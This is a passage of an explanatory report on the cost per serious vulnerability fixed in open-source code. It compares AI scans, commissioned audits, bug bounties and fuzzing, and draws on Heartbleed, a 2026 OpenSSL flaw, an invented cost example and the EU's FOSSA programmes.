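# The cost-effectiveness of AI scanning and human-funded audits for securing critical open-source code

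## Shared code, security flaws and the ways of finding them

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, copy and build into a product, usually without paying for it. Most commercial programs contain some. Black Duck, which sells tools for checking such code, found open-source components in 98% of the 947 codebases it examined across 17 industries, according to Digital IT News' *Black Duck 2026 OSSRA Report*. A security flaw in a popular component is therefore a flaw in many products at once. Since 2014, foundations, companies and governments have paid people to look for these flaws before attackers find them, and since 2025 people have also used AI models to look for them.

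### Heartbleed and the project behind it

Heartbleed, the flaw that prompted much of this spending, became public on 7 April 2014. It was a mistake in OpenSSL, a library (ready-made code that other programs call) that encrypts traffic between computers using TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. A TLS extension called heartbeat lets either computer check that the other is still there. One side sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back. OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the actual length. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back those few bytes followed by whatever lay next to them in the server's memory. The length is stored in two bytes, which caps each reply at about 64 kilobytes, but the attacker could repeat the request to get more.

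Codenomicon, a security firm and one of Heartbleed's two independent discoverers, tested the attack on its own servers. In *The Heartbleed Bug* (2014), its engineers reported that they stole their own secret keys, passwords, emails and business documents, and that the attack left nothing abnormal in the logs.

The mistake entered OpenSSL's code in December 2011 and was in released software for just over two years from 14 March 2012. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014) estimated that it exposed between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular on the web. The range is wide because their scans began two days after the announcement, when many operators had already repaired their servers, so they had to estimate the earlier exposure indirectly. They got the upper figure by multiplying the 60% of encrypted sites that supported heartbeat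 by the 91% of those that ran affected web server software. For the lower figure, they used a survey from before the announcement, in which 32.6% of sites offered newer versions of TLS that had arrived in OpenSSL together with heartbeat, and 72.7% of those ran affected server software. In traffic recorded at four sites, they found no attacks from before the announcement, but attempts from almost 700 sources after it, the earliest within a day.

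The project behind this library was tiny. Steve Marquess, who raised its money, described its finances that April in an essay, *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride* (copy at Zeus News). Donations came to about $2,000 a year. Most income came from contract work at $250 an hour, and total revenue had never passed $1 million in a year. With few exceptions, the contracts paid for work that particular customers wanted and left nothing for code review or security. One developer, Stephen Henson, had no conventional job besides OpenSSL; Marquess thought the project needed at least six people full-time. Money alone would not have fixed this quickly, because the project already had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody qualified had time to work on.

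ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, calculated that $2,000 buys about 20 hours a year of a good programmer's attention, for more than half a million lines of code. That excludes contract income and unpaid work, but it is probably a roughly accurate measure of the money available for general maintenance. Grants came later. OpenSSL (2023) says the Linux Foundation's Core Infrastructure Initiative paid two full-time salaries for three years and funded a security audit.

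A bigger staff might not have caught Heartbleed. Anyone could read the code, OpenSSL's own team had reviewed it, and academic researchers, large companies and government agencies all had reasons to read it closely. None of them reported the flaw for two years. Marquess concluded that "the mystery is why it hasn't happened more often".

An open-source project's maintainers decide what goes into it and release it. OpenSSL was not unusual in having so few. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Usage Trends and Security Challenges Revealed in New Study* reports that a handful of contributors develop much of the most widely used open-source code. In a 2024 survey covered in Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*, 60% of maintainers called themselves unpaid hobbyists, and 24% did the work as an explicit part of a salaried job.

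### Bugs, vulnerabilities and severity

A bug is any mistake that makes a program misbehave. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm, and deciding which bugs qualify takes judgement. OpenSSL's *Security Policy*, for instance, excludes flaws that only crash the project's command-line tool and attacks that require measuring a machine's power consumption. The developers may still fix these problems.

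Vulnerabilities that qualify normally get an entry in a public catalogue, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Each entry has a number, such as CVE-2014-0160 for Heartbleed, which lets everyone tell which flaw an update repairs but doesn't indicate how severe the flaw is. The catalogue is also an imperfect count of vulnerabilities. Heartbleed briefly had two numbers because its two discoverers reported it through different channels.

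OpenSSL's policy rates the severity of a flaw as low, moderate, high or critical. A critical flaw is one that affects common configurations and that attackers can probably exploit. The policy's first example is a large leak of server memory, which fairly describes Heartbleed. The project added the critical level in 2015 because it had found "high" too broad, as it explained in *New severity level, "Critical"* (2015).

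A flaw's severity rating depends as much on how people use the software as on the coding mistake. In January 2026, OpenSSL announced two flaws of the same kind, in which a malicious file or message could make the library write past the end of a small block of memory. Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, rated one moderate because the attack requires a type of file that usually holds a user's own private keys and that programs rarely accept from strangers. The other involved encrypted messages, which anyone can send, and he rated it high.

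Outsiders often rate the same flaws by formula, usually CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System), which turns a few properties of a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. OpenSSL refuses to use CVSS, arguing that it takes too little account of how widely people use the library and how likely a given configuration is to be affected. In *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists Heartbleed as 5.0 ("medium") under version 2 of the formula and 7.5 ("high") under version 3, so a count of only high scores under version 2 would have missed it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026) lists the encrypted-message flaw as critical, above OpenSSL's own rating of high.

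Here a serious vulnerability means one that the maintainers or an independent reviewer rate high or critical. Few vulnerabilities are serious. The latest OpenSSL release fixed 16 vulnerabilities, three moderate and 13 low, according to Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Serious vulnerabilities are also rare in curl, a tool and library for transferring data that runs on a vast number of devices. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2025), counted about eighty confirmed vulnerabilities in roughly five years in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, two of them above medium. At that ratio, the price per serious vulnerability is about forty times the price per vulnerability. Serious vulnerabilities still appear, though, and in September 2026 OpenSSL fixed another high-severity flaw that could leak memory, as Lojo (2026) reported in *OpenSSL Fixes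 DTLS Memory Leak*.

### From discovery to installed fix

CVE-2025-15467, the encrypted-message flaw, shows the usual route. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, found it with the company's automated analyser. Messages of this type carry a short value that the recipient's software needs for decryption. OpenSSL copied this value into a 16-byte space without checking that it fit, so a longer value overflowed into neighbouring memory. Heartbleed also involved an unchecked length supplied by an outsider, but it made OpenSSL read beyond the intended memory, whereas this flaw made it write there. The overflow happened before OpenSSL checked that the message was genuine. AISLE's *OpenSSL Stack Overflow* says that an attacker could reliably cause a crash. Running the attacker's own code would probably require further flaws.

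Fort reported it privately on 14 December 2025. Under coordinated disclosure, which is the normal practice, the finder tells the maintainers and keeps the flaw secret until a fix is released or a deadline passes. This depends on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime. Neel Mehta of Google found Heartbleed on 21 March 2014, and Google told OpenSSL on 1 April. Codenomicon found it independently the next day. When the OpenSSL team heard on 7 April that a second group had found it, they released the fix that day, and Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper learned of the flaw at the same time as the public.

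The next step is triage, in which maintainers decide whether a report is real, whether it is a security matter and how severe it is. OpenSSL has a response team for this, drawn from its two governing bodies and from developers who volunteer. At curl in 2025, seven experienced maintainers did the work. They spent anywhere from hours to several days on a report, and several of them often worked on the same one. Most reports turned out not to describe a security problem.

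Someone then has to write the patch. Igor Ustinov, working with the OpenSSL project, wrote the one for this flaw, and Fort himself wrote those for some of the less severe flaws in the same advisory. Developers handle a high-severity patch in private because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. At curl, where the testing system works only on public code, the maintainers waited until about 48 hours before a release to add such a patch.

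Before releasing a security fix, OpenSSL sends details and patches to the makers of operating systems so that they can prepare their own updates. In *Security Policy Update on prenotifications* (2020), the project complained that these notices "use up a lot of our time". Each recipient needs individual attention, and their test results can lead to changes in the patch and the advisory up to the last minute.

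OpenSSL released the fix on 27 January 2026, 44 days after the report; its current policy aims for no more than a month at this severity. Because many users stay on older versions, the developers had to supply the fix for each of the five affected versions they still supported. Adapting a fix to older code is called backporting, and companies that ship their own modified copies of OpenSSL often have to do it again. The team did not examine versions 3.1 and 3.2, which were out of support.

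On 10 February, Jan Lübbe of the firm Pengutronix reported that a second type of message triggered the same flaw, and Mraz (2026) revised the published warning in *OpenSSL Security Advisory (updated text for CVE-2025-15467)*. The repaired versions stayed the same, so people who had already updated did not need to do so again. But anyone who had decided from the January text that the flaw did not affect them had to check again.

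Operating-system makers such as Oracle then publish their own notices, and national agencies such as France's CERT-FR pass on OpenSSL's advisories. Finally, whoever runs the machine has to install the update. After Heartbleed, the hundred most popular sites had all done so within 48 hours, but Durumeric and colleagues found that 3% of encrypted sites among the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later. Some repairs were also incomplete. A server that had leaked its secret key needed a new key and a new certificate, the file that vouches for the key. Of the sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of the sites that did so reused the old key, which made the replacement worthless. When the researchers wrote to the operators of still-vulnerable machines, patching rose by 47%.

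### Four ways of searching

In a hired audit, a sponsor pays security specialists to review a codebase for a fixed period and within an agreed scope. The specialists read the code, question the maintainers, run tests and report what they find. The fee covers their time, so it is the same whether they find ten serious flaws or none. The audit does not cover code added after the contract ends.

In a bug bounty, anyone may search for flaws and claim a reward if the maintainers accept their report. The reward is normally larger for a more severe flaw. In 2025, people who found vulnerabilities in curl could claim a reward from an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, once the maintainers had closed the case. The sponsor pays nothing for a wrong report, but a maintainer still has to read it.

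Fuzzing automates the search for flaws. A program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs, many of them malformed, feeds them to the software under test and records which ones make it fail. Someone first has to write a small piece of code that connects the fuzzer to the part worth testing, but after that it can run continuously for the price of the computing. A fuzzer can miss flaws that cause no visible failure. A server answering a Heartbleed request, for example, usually kept running normally, so a fuzzer would need an added memory checker, which stops the program as soon as it reads memory it should not.

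In an AI scan, a language model reads the code, looks for possible flaws and tests them with tools, for example by building a malicious message and running the program on it. The model's developer or the sponsor pays for the computing. The scan produces a list of candidates, which are possible vulnerabilities that no person has yet checked. The true-positive rate is the share of candidates that prove real when checked. AISLE points out that CVE-2025-15467 had gone undetected through years of fuzzing and human review. This is good evidence that a scan can find flaws that other methods miss, but we cannot tell from one flaw how often scans do so or at what price.

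A foundation or government choosing between these methods with a fixed sum to spend needs to know how many serious vulnerabilities each would get fixed, and how much of the work would fall to people it doesn't fund. The public record for CVE-2025-15467 names the finder, the developer who wrote the fix and the engineer who corrected the warning, but it doesn't show how many hours any of them spent or who paid for that time.

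## How to calculate the cost per serious vulnerability fixed

To compare the prices of audits, bounties, fuzzing and AI scans, a sponsor needs a result that all of them can lead to. The most useful one is a serious vulnerability that maintainers have fixed in a released version. Its price is everything that anyone spends on the search and its aftermath, divided by the number of such fixes:

cost per serious fix = (discovery + triage + reporting + fixing + release + overhead) ÷ serious vulnerabilities fixed

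| Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Computing, tools or specialists' time, including searches that find nothing |
| Triage | Hours spent checking candidates, including the false ones |
| Reporting | Writing up the flaw, showing how to reproduce it, answering the maintainers' questions |
| Fixing | Writing, reviewing and testing the patch, and backporting it to older versions |
| Release | Warning operating-system makers, publishing the new version and the advisory |
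| Overhead | Managing contracts and staff, building the software that runs the model or fuzzer |

A cost counts no matter who bears it. If a volunteer spends a weekend on a patch, the cost is what the project would have to pay someone equally skilled to write it. The number of fixes depends on four things:

serious vulnerabilities fixed = candidates × true-positive rate × share of real flaws that are serious × share of those that maintainers fix

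*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) proposes a similar formula. It adds up the costs of generating candidates, validating them, showing what an attacker could do with them, preparing a fix and getting it through the maintainers' review. It then divides the total by the number of accepted vulnerabilities of any severity, rather than by the number of candidates, since many candidates are false. Counting only serious vulnerabilities that have been fixed gives a higher cost per vulnerability from the same data.

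Published prices usually leave some of these costs out. In April 2026, Anthropic published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reported that 1,000 runs of the company's new Claude model on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. Taking "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, Pesoli and colleagues calculate that each finding cost at most $417 to $833 to discover. Anthropic also pays contractors to check reports before it sends them out, and maintainers then have to deal with those they receive, but Pesoli and colleagues found no figures for the hours either group spends.

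Maintainers' time is the easiest cost to miss because nobody bills for it. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, said a report takes two to eight hours of "unbudgeted, unallocated time". Pesoli and colleagues want anyone who publishes the results of an AI search to state the hours that checkers and maintainers spent, the number of candidates before and after removing duplicates, the severities, the state of the patches and the cost of failed runs. With those figures, a reader could fill in most of the formula.

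### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A foundation pays $20,000 for an AI scan of one library, and the scan yields 40 candidate flaws. Security specialists spend eight hours on each, including writing the report if the flaw is real, which costs $48,000 at $150 an hour. Of the 40, 36 are real flaws, 12 of them serious and 24 lesser.

The library's maintainers, whose time is valued at $100 an hour, spend 20 hours fixing each of nine serious flaws ($18,000) and ten hours fixing each of the 24 less serious ones ($24,000). These hours include releasing the fixes. The other three serious flaws remain unfixed. For simplicity, the example assumes no overhead.

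The total cost is $110,000, or about $12,200 per serious vulnerability fixed. That is about 24 times the $500 per candidate obtained for the same project by dividing the $20,000 scan cost by the 40 candidates.

The foundation could also publish prices in between. If it counted only what it paid for the scan and the specialists, the price would be about $7,600 per serious fix. If it stopped using the specialists and sent all 40 candidates straight to the maintainers, the price would drop to about $2,200, but the maintainers would have to do the triage. A sponsor can therefore make a programme look cheaper by moving work onto people it doesn't pay.

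### Which numbers matter most

The table below changes one number at a time. When the true-positive rate changes, a third of the real flaws are still serious, and the fix rate (the share of serious flaws that maintainers fix) is still three-quarters.

| Change to the example | Total cost | Serious fixes | Cost per serious fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $110,000 | 9 | $12,200 |
| True-positive rate of 60%, down from 90% | $96,000 | 6 | $16,000 |
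| True-positive rate of 30% | $82,000 | 3 | $27,300 |
| Fix rate of 50%, down from 75% | $104,000 | 6 | $17,300 |
| Fix rate of 25% | $98,000 | 3 | $32,700 |
| Free scan | $90,000 | 9 | $10,000 |
| Triage in two hours per candidate | $74,000 | 9 | $8,200 |

A fall in the fix rate raises the cost per serious vulnerability fixed slightly more than an equal proportional fall in the true-positive rate. If fewer candidates are real, maintainers have fewer lesser flaws to repair, which partly offsets the increase. But the sponsor has already paid to find, check and report any serious flaw that maintainers leave unfixed.

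The fix rate can also be lower in practice. According to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of its findings in open-source code, outside firms had confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed by 2 November 2026, but only about one in eight of the flaws reported to maintainers had a patch. Many of those reports are recent, so the share should rise. If maintainers in the invented example fixed one in eight real flaws, at the same rate for serious and lesser ones, the cost per serious fix would be about $49,000.

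A true-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a true positive. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 bugs an earlier Claude model reported to the makers of the Firefox browser were real. Pesoli and colleagues count 22 accepted vulnerabilities among the same 112 reports, 14 of them rated high. The formula should use the 20% of reports that were accepted as vulnerabilities, not the 100% that were real bugs.

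Even a free scan would lower the example's cost per serious fix by only 18%. Faster triage would save more. Elastic, a software company, says that its automated system triages a typical bug bounty report for about $2 and agrees with human engineers 85% of the time. At that price, triage would add almost nothing to the example's cost, and each serious fix would cost about $6,900. But a 15% error rate would mean around six wrong decisions in 40, and any serious flaw the system wrongly dismissed would stay in the code. Fixing would also then make up two-thirds of the cost. In *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, similarly expects that clearing one step will leave projects stuck at the next.

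### Mistakes in counting the fixes

The number of serious fixes depends on who rates the flaws. As with OpenSSL, maintainers and outsiders who use the CVSS formula can disagree widely. In late 2024, the curl team rated a flaw in curl as low severity, but CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, scored it 9.1 out of 10, which is critical. Stenberg (2025), in *CVSS is dead to us*, describes asking CISA to lower the score to 5.3. Within ninety minutes, CISA had changed it to 3.4 without explanation.

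Such disagreements are common. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared the scores in the US National Vulnerability Database with those from 266 organisations that issue CVE numbers. For 73% of these organisations, the assessment of a typical flaw differed from the database's on at least one of the formula's eight inputs, though they found that agreement has improved since 2025. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) reports a survey in which 59 users of the formula rated the same flaws a second time, and 68% of them gave different severities than before.

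If an independent reviewer lowered four of the example's nine fixed flaws from high to medium, the cost per serious fix would rise from $12,200 to $22,000, even though the amount of work hadn't changed. A comparison between methods therefore needs the same people to rate the flaws from each. A model's own ratings are a weak substitute. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model on 89% of 198 reports, but the maintainers may still disagree with both.

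Some fixes are also incomplete. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's effect on vulnerability research, cites a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely. The date of the count makes a larger difference. The review also found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026 while the time from report to fix barely changed, so any recent campaign has a long list of flaws awaiting patches. Its cost per fix will fall as those patches arrive. If the maintainers in the example later fixed the remaining three serious flaws, the cost per fix would drop to about $9,700. A scan from last month can be compared fairly with an audit from three years ago only if both counts stop after the same number of months.

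Duplicates can inflate the count within a programme or between programmes. In November 2026, Anthropic lowered its total of reported flaws after finding that many duplicated its other findings, according to the notes to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Its true-positive rate still includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Two sponsors that report the same flaw may each claim the fix, so adding up their results would count it twice. The total cost includes what both spent looking for the flaw, but there is only one fix to count.

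Somebody else might also have found the flaw soon anyway. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of secretly held vulnerabilities each year. The rate may now be higher for flaws that AI can find. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, wrote in April 2026 that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaws within the few days it takes to merge a fix (Greg KH (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). The kernel's *Security bugs* documentation now requires anyone who found a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day.

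To allow for this, a sponsor should compare what happened with what would have happened without the programme. If three of the nine serious flaws in the example would have been found and fixed within weeks anyway, the programme produced six additional fixes. Triaging and fixing those three flaws would have cost $9,600 even without the programme, so the additional cost is $100,400, or about $16,700 per additional fix. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but a sponsor can estimate it roughly from how often other people report the same flaws. Finding a flaw a few weeks early still has some value, particularly if attackers use the same tools.

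### Mistakes in counting the costs

The worst flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD came from a run that cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known which of the thousand runs would succeed. The cost of finding that flaw is therefore a share of the $20,000 spent on the whole campaign, including the unsuccessful runs.

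Comparisons between projects can also leave out unsuccessful searches. *Raise or Check?* (2026) examines strategies for deciding how much extra fuzzing a piece of code needs, and measures how many fuzzing sessions each strategy takes per vulnerability. Its project-by-project comparison excludes any project where one of the two strategies found nothing, because the ratio can't be calculated when the number of vulnerabilities is zero. But a sponsor pays for those searches too. Dividing the total cost across all projects by the total number of fixes includes them.

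Tests on known flaws also leave out the cost of failed searches. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a model directed to the right part of a program doesn't have to do most of the search. If it recognises an old flaw there for a few dollars, we learn little about what it costs to find a new one in a large codebase with no hints.

Donated computing causes a similar error. A company that scans code with its own model on its own machines may pay much less than its customers would, and a project that receives free credits may record no discovery cost. If a donor had covered the scan in the invented example, the foundation's accounts would show $10,000 per serious fix, but a foundation without a donor would need another $20,000 to do the same thing. A sponsor should count the computing at the price the sponsor would have to pay.

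Audits have the opposite problem, because they often produce useful things besides fixes. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranges audits, spent $472,000 on work for seven projects in 2024. OSTIF's *2024 Sovereign Tech Agency Security Audit Impact Report* divides this sum by the total number of findings and testing tools built or improved, and gets an average of $3,000. Dividing it by the 50 security issues fixed gives about $9,400. OSTIF doesn't break down the fixed issues by severity, so neither figure is a cost per serious fix.

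The auditors also delivered tools and threat models, which are written analyses of who might attack a program and how. Counting each tool as a fix would treat a new fuzzing test as equal to a repaired vulnerability, but ignoring the tools would treat them as worthless. It is fairer to subtract what the sponsor would have paid for the tools and threat models separately from the total cost before dividing by the number of fixes, if anyone can estimate that amount. Otherwise, it is better to give the full cost per fix and list what else the money bought.

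AI scans also have by-products. In the invented example, checking and fixing the 24 lesser flaws cost $52,800, almost half of the total. Assigning all of that to the nine serious fixes overstates their cost if the lesser repairs were worth having, but is reasonable if the maintainers would rather have spent those weeks on something else.

### Easy flaws, hard flaws and the next dollar

Some flaws are much easier to find than others, so the first search of a codebase usually has the lowest cost per flaw found. Carlini and colleagues say that in heavily audited software almost all the trivial bugs are gone, and the rest are hard to find. A method tried on neglected code will therefore look cheaper than one tried on OpenSSL, even if it is worse. The fair test is to run both methods on the same version of the same code, because if the flaws found by the first are fixed before the second starts,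 the second has a harder search.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models this decline as a power law, in which the rate of discovery falls quickly at first and then very slowly. The steepness depends on both the code and the search method. In the paper's simulations, the simplest type of fuzzer stopped finding vulnerabilities after a few months, while three other approaches were still finding new ones ten years later. A cheap method with a steep decline could therefore be the most cost-effective option over one month but not over five years.

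A sponsor deciding whether to spend more needs to know the marginal cost, meaning the price of the next fix, rather than the average cost so far. Suppose the foundation in the example pays for a second $20,000 scan of the same library. It yields ten new candidates, of which nine are real and three are serious, and the maintainers fix two serious flaws and all six lesser ones. At the same hourly rates, the second round costs $42,000, or $21,000 per serious fix. The average over both rounds rises only to $13,800, which makes the second scan look like much better value than it was.

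Medical researchers face the same difficulty with cancer screening. *Interpreting cost-effectiveness ratios in a cost-effectiveness analysis of risk-tailored prostate screening* criticises an earlier study for averaging results over everyone screened each time it extended screening to lower-risk men. The good results from high-risk men hid how little each extension achieved.

The marginal cost of finding flaws by fuzzing can rise steeply. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines found the same flaws in half the time, but finding each additional flaw within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines. If one machine finds one flaw in a day and every doubling adds one more, finding ten in a day takes 512 machines. The average is about 51 machine-days per flaw, but the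 tenth flaw alone adds 256.

*Raise or Check?* found a similar trade-off in its simulations. The most successful strategy triggered vulnerabilities at a rate of 2.78% and took about 680 sessions per vulnerability, while another had a rate of 2.32% and took about 180. It is unclear whether AI scans follow the curve Böhme and Falk found, because their result concerns programs that generate inputs at random, and a better model might find flaws that an older one would miss however many times it was run.

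### Why a cheap fix may remove little risk

The formula counts every serious fix equally, but attackers never use most vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues cite a count by the security firm VulnCheck in which, by the end of 2025, attackers were known to have exploited only about 1% of the vulnerabilities catalogued that year. The true share is probably higher, because some attacks go unnoticed. Still, a programme could fix dozens of flaws cheaply without preventing a single attack. Even when a fix closes one route, attackers can switch to another, such as stealing passwords or bribing an employee.

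A fix protects only the people who install it. In companies, a patch for software on staff computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines, according to research that Lbath and colleagues cite. A fix's value depends on where people run the code and what they use it for, and the formula includes neither.

The number of fixes is also a poor guide to how many flaws remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. If they mark 100 fish and 20 of the next 100 they catch are marked, the lake holds roughly 500. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) explains why this method fails for fuzzing. It is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and the method requires independent samples, but program outputs are not independent. AI scans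 probably share the second problem. If many people run similar models on the same code and keep finding the same flaws, the method will give a low estimate of how many remain, but the models may all be missing the same ones.

Finding and fixing vulnerabilities may not noticeably reduce the number left. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear depletion in mature software and another that found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits. If a library has hundreds of serious flaws, an attacker can still exploit the rest after nine are fixed. Nine fixes at $12,200 each would remove far more risk from a library that started with only ten.

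## Human audits paid for by foundations and governments

Seventeen days after the Heartbleed announcement, the Linux Foundation launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative, through which technology companies would jointly fund open-source projects they all depended on. Coyle (2014), in *New Initiative Gets Companies to Fund Open Source Projects*, named 13 companies among the first backers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Five more had joined by late May, according to the Linux Foundation (2014). Pledges then totaled $5.4 million, according to the headline of Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014). Coyle gives each pledge as $100,000 over three years, but 18 such pledges would total only $1.8 million. The $5.4 million figure is consistent with each company pledging $100,000 a year for three years.

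This was a small sum for the work. At an assumed $150,000 a year per developer, it would employ 12 people for three years, and Marquess had thought that OpenSSL alone needed six. Besides the two salaries at OpenSSL, the initiative paid the non-profit Open Crypto Audit Project to audit the library. It also supported OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, and the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in sync. eWeek's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed* reported that Jim Zemlin, the foundation's executive director, would not disclose how much each project received. Outsiders therefore can't work out what the OpenSSL audit cost per flaw.

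The fund hardly grew after its first weeks. Silicon UK's *Linux Foundation’s CII Continues To Fund Open-Source Security Efforts* put its commitments at roughly $5.5 million in 2015, when the email encryption program GnuPG became a recipient. In 2020, the Linux Foundation folded the initiative into the new Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

### The European Union's audits and bounties

Heartbleed and Shellshock, another serious flaw of 2014, also prompted two members of the European Parliament, Julia Reda and Max Andersson, to propose a public programme, the Free and Open Source Software Audit (FOSSA). The pilot ran in 2015 and 2016 on a budget of €1 million (Spadafora, *EU to fund bug bounty program for top open-source software*). It paid for developing a method and for auditing two programs chosen by public vote, the Apache web server and the password manager KeePass.

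The European Commission hired the Spanish company Everis to audit the Apache web server. Van Gulik (2016) reported in *Feedback from The Apache Software Foundation on the Free and Open Source* that Everis's first draft contained many false positives and dwelt on obscure build tools, including one for OS/2, an operating system from the 1980s. Apache's developers then worked with Everis to improve the report. None of the flaws in the final version was particularly severe, so the developers could discuss them on a public mailing list instead of in private.

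Van Gulik's main complaint was that minor findings took Apache's volunteers away from their existing backlog of known weaknesses. Searching for unknown flaws therefore improves security only if it finds something severe enough to justify the interruption.

A needless repair can make the code worse. Van Gulik gave the example of a program that requests memory through a function called mallocOrDie, which stops the program if no memory is available. An old-fashioned scanner finds no error check after the request and reports a flaw. A volunteer who adds the check makes the code harder to test and may introduce a real bug. Van Gulik considered the output of automated tools "generally a negative contribution to security", even after some human vetting. But he said a report of a specific flaw that explained how an attacker could use it was almost always worth receiving. For minor flaws, he asked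 auditors to send a patch and a test, which is often less work for them than writing a polished report.

He didn't say how many hours Apache's volunteers spent, and this was one audit of one mature project. Still, his point is consistent with the invented example in the previous section, where the maintainers spent 240 hours on the lesser flaws and 180 on the serious ones.

The second project, EU-FOSSA 2, ran from 2017 to 2020 and replaced audits with bug bounties. It began with a six-week trial on the media player VLC, which found six bugs and left some of the prize money unspent. In the European Commission's *EU-FOSSA 2 WP5 D5.1 Final Report, Lessons Learned, and Outlook for Continuation* (2020), the project's staff took this trial as proof that bounties are better than code reviews at finding bugs, and they cancelled the reviews they had planned. The trial was weak evidence for this because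 the two methods had been used on different programs; the pilot's auditors had examined Apache and KeePass.

The European Commission then ran bug bounties for 15 programs. It offered €3,000 to €25,000 for a critical flaw, plus 20% if the finder also supplied a fix, according to its *Commission announces bug bounty awards* (2019). Researchers submitted 633 reports, and the projects accepted 195 (31%), including 26 rated critical or high severity. Rewards totaled €200,870, or about €7,700 per serious flaw.

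But the rewards were only a small part of the spending. The Commission allocated €1.16 million to the project's security work, which also included the bounty companies' fees, three hackathons and improvements to Drupal, a system for running websites. Dividing that by the 26 serious flaws gives about €44,500 each. This figure overstates the cost of the bounties because it includes the hackathons, where developers found and fixed other flaws. It also leaves out the maintainers' time and project management, which cost €514,140 across the whole programme. The bounties cost more than €7,700 per serious flaw, but the accounts don't separate the items well enough to calculate how much more.

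The number of serious flaws is also in doubt. PortSwigger's *EU-funded vulnerability disclosure platform paid out more than $220k over 18 months* put it at 70, which would reduce the rewards per serious flaw to about €2,900. The Commission's figure of 26 counts "final accepted" flaws, so reviewers may have lowered many of the initial ratings. The total number of accepted bugs is no better as a guide, because the bounties run by HackerOne produced 138 accepted bugs, ten of them serious, while those run by Intigriti and Deloitte produced only 57, of which 16 were serious.

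Intigriti and Deloitte warned that bounty hunters show little interest in libraries and prefer complete applications, where they can be more creative. Bounties may therefore be least effective for code like OpenSSL, which users never see. The two firms also depended on the goodwill of maintainers, who had not asked for the bounties but had to check the reports and spot duplicates. At Robinson's estimate of two to eight hours per report, 633 reports would take about 1,300 to 5,100 hours. The bounty companies may have rejected some reports before maintainers saw them, but nobody recorded how much time the rest took.

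### Bounties and salaried researchers

Van Gulik had predicted much of this in 2016. An expert can need weeks or months to find a difficult flaw in mature code, and the usual reward doesn't cover that time, particularly when only the first finder gets paid. He expected the best people to take part for the credit or for their employers' publicity, while the money attracted many less skilled people whose reports volunteers would have to read. Bounty hunters also have no reason to report design problems or simplify the code. Volunteers might start leaving dull security work to those who get paid for it. Economists would call this an externality, because the sponsor pays the finder and the maintainers deal with the side effects without having agreed to them.

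*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), the best-known early study of bounties, was much more favourable. It examined three years of rewards for flaws in two web browsers. Google had paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome (roughly $1,200 each), and Mozilla about $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox (roughly $3,000 each). These reports accounted for 28% of the vulnerabilities that Chrome's developers patched and listed in security advisories over the period, and 24% of Firefox's. Each programme cost a little over $190,000 a year, which the three researchers concluded compared favourably with hiring full-time security researchers.

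These prices are more than a decade old and cover only the rewards. Google and Mozilla also employed engineers who could assess the reports and repair the browsers. A volunteer project that offered the same rewards would still need people to do this. A salaried researcher can also spend a month on code that outsiders find boring, or help fix flaws that others have found, and a count of reported flaws doesn't measure the value of that work. The study is therefore good evidence that bounties are a cheap way to find flaws in a popular application with a paid security team, but much weaker evidence about a library with two maintainers.

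The Commission has continued to fund bounties. One for the project management program OpenProject ended in June 2026, according to OpenProject's *Securing open source together*.

### How a commissioned audit runs

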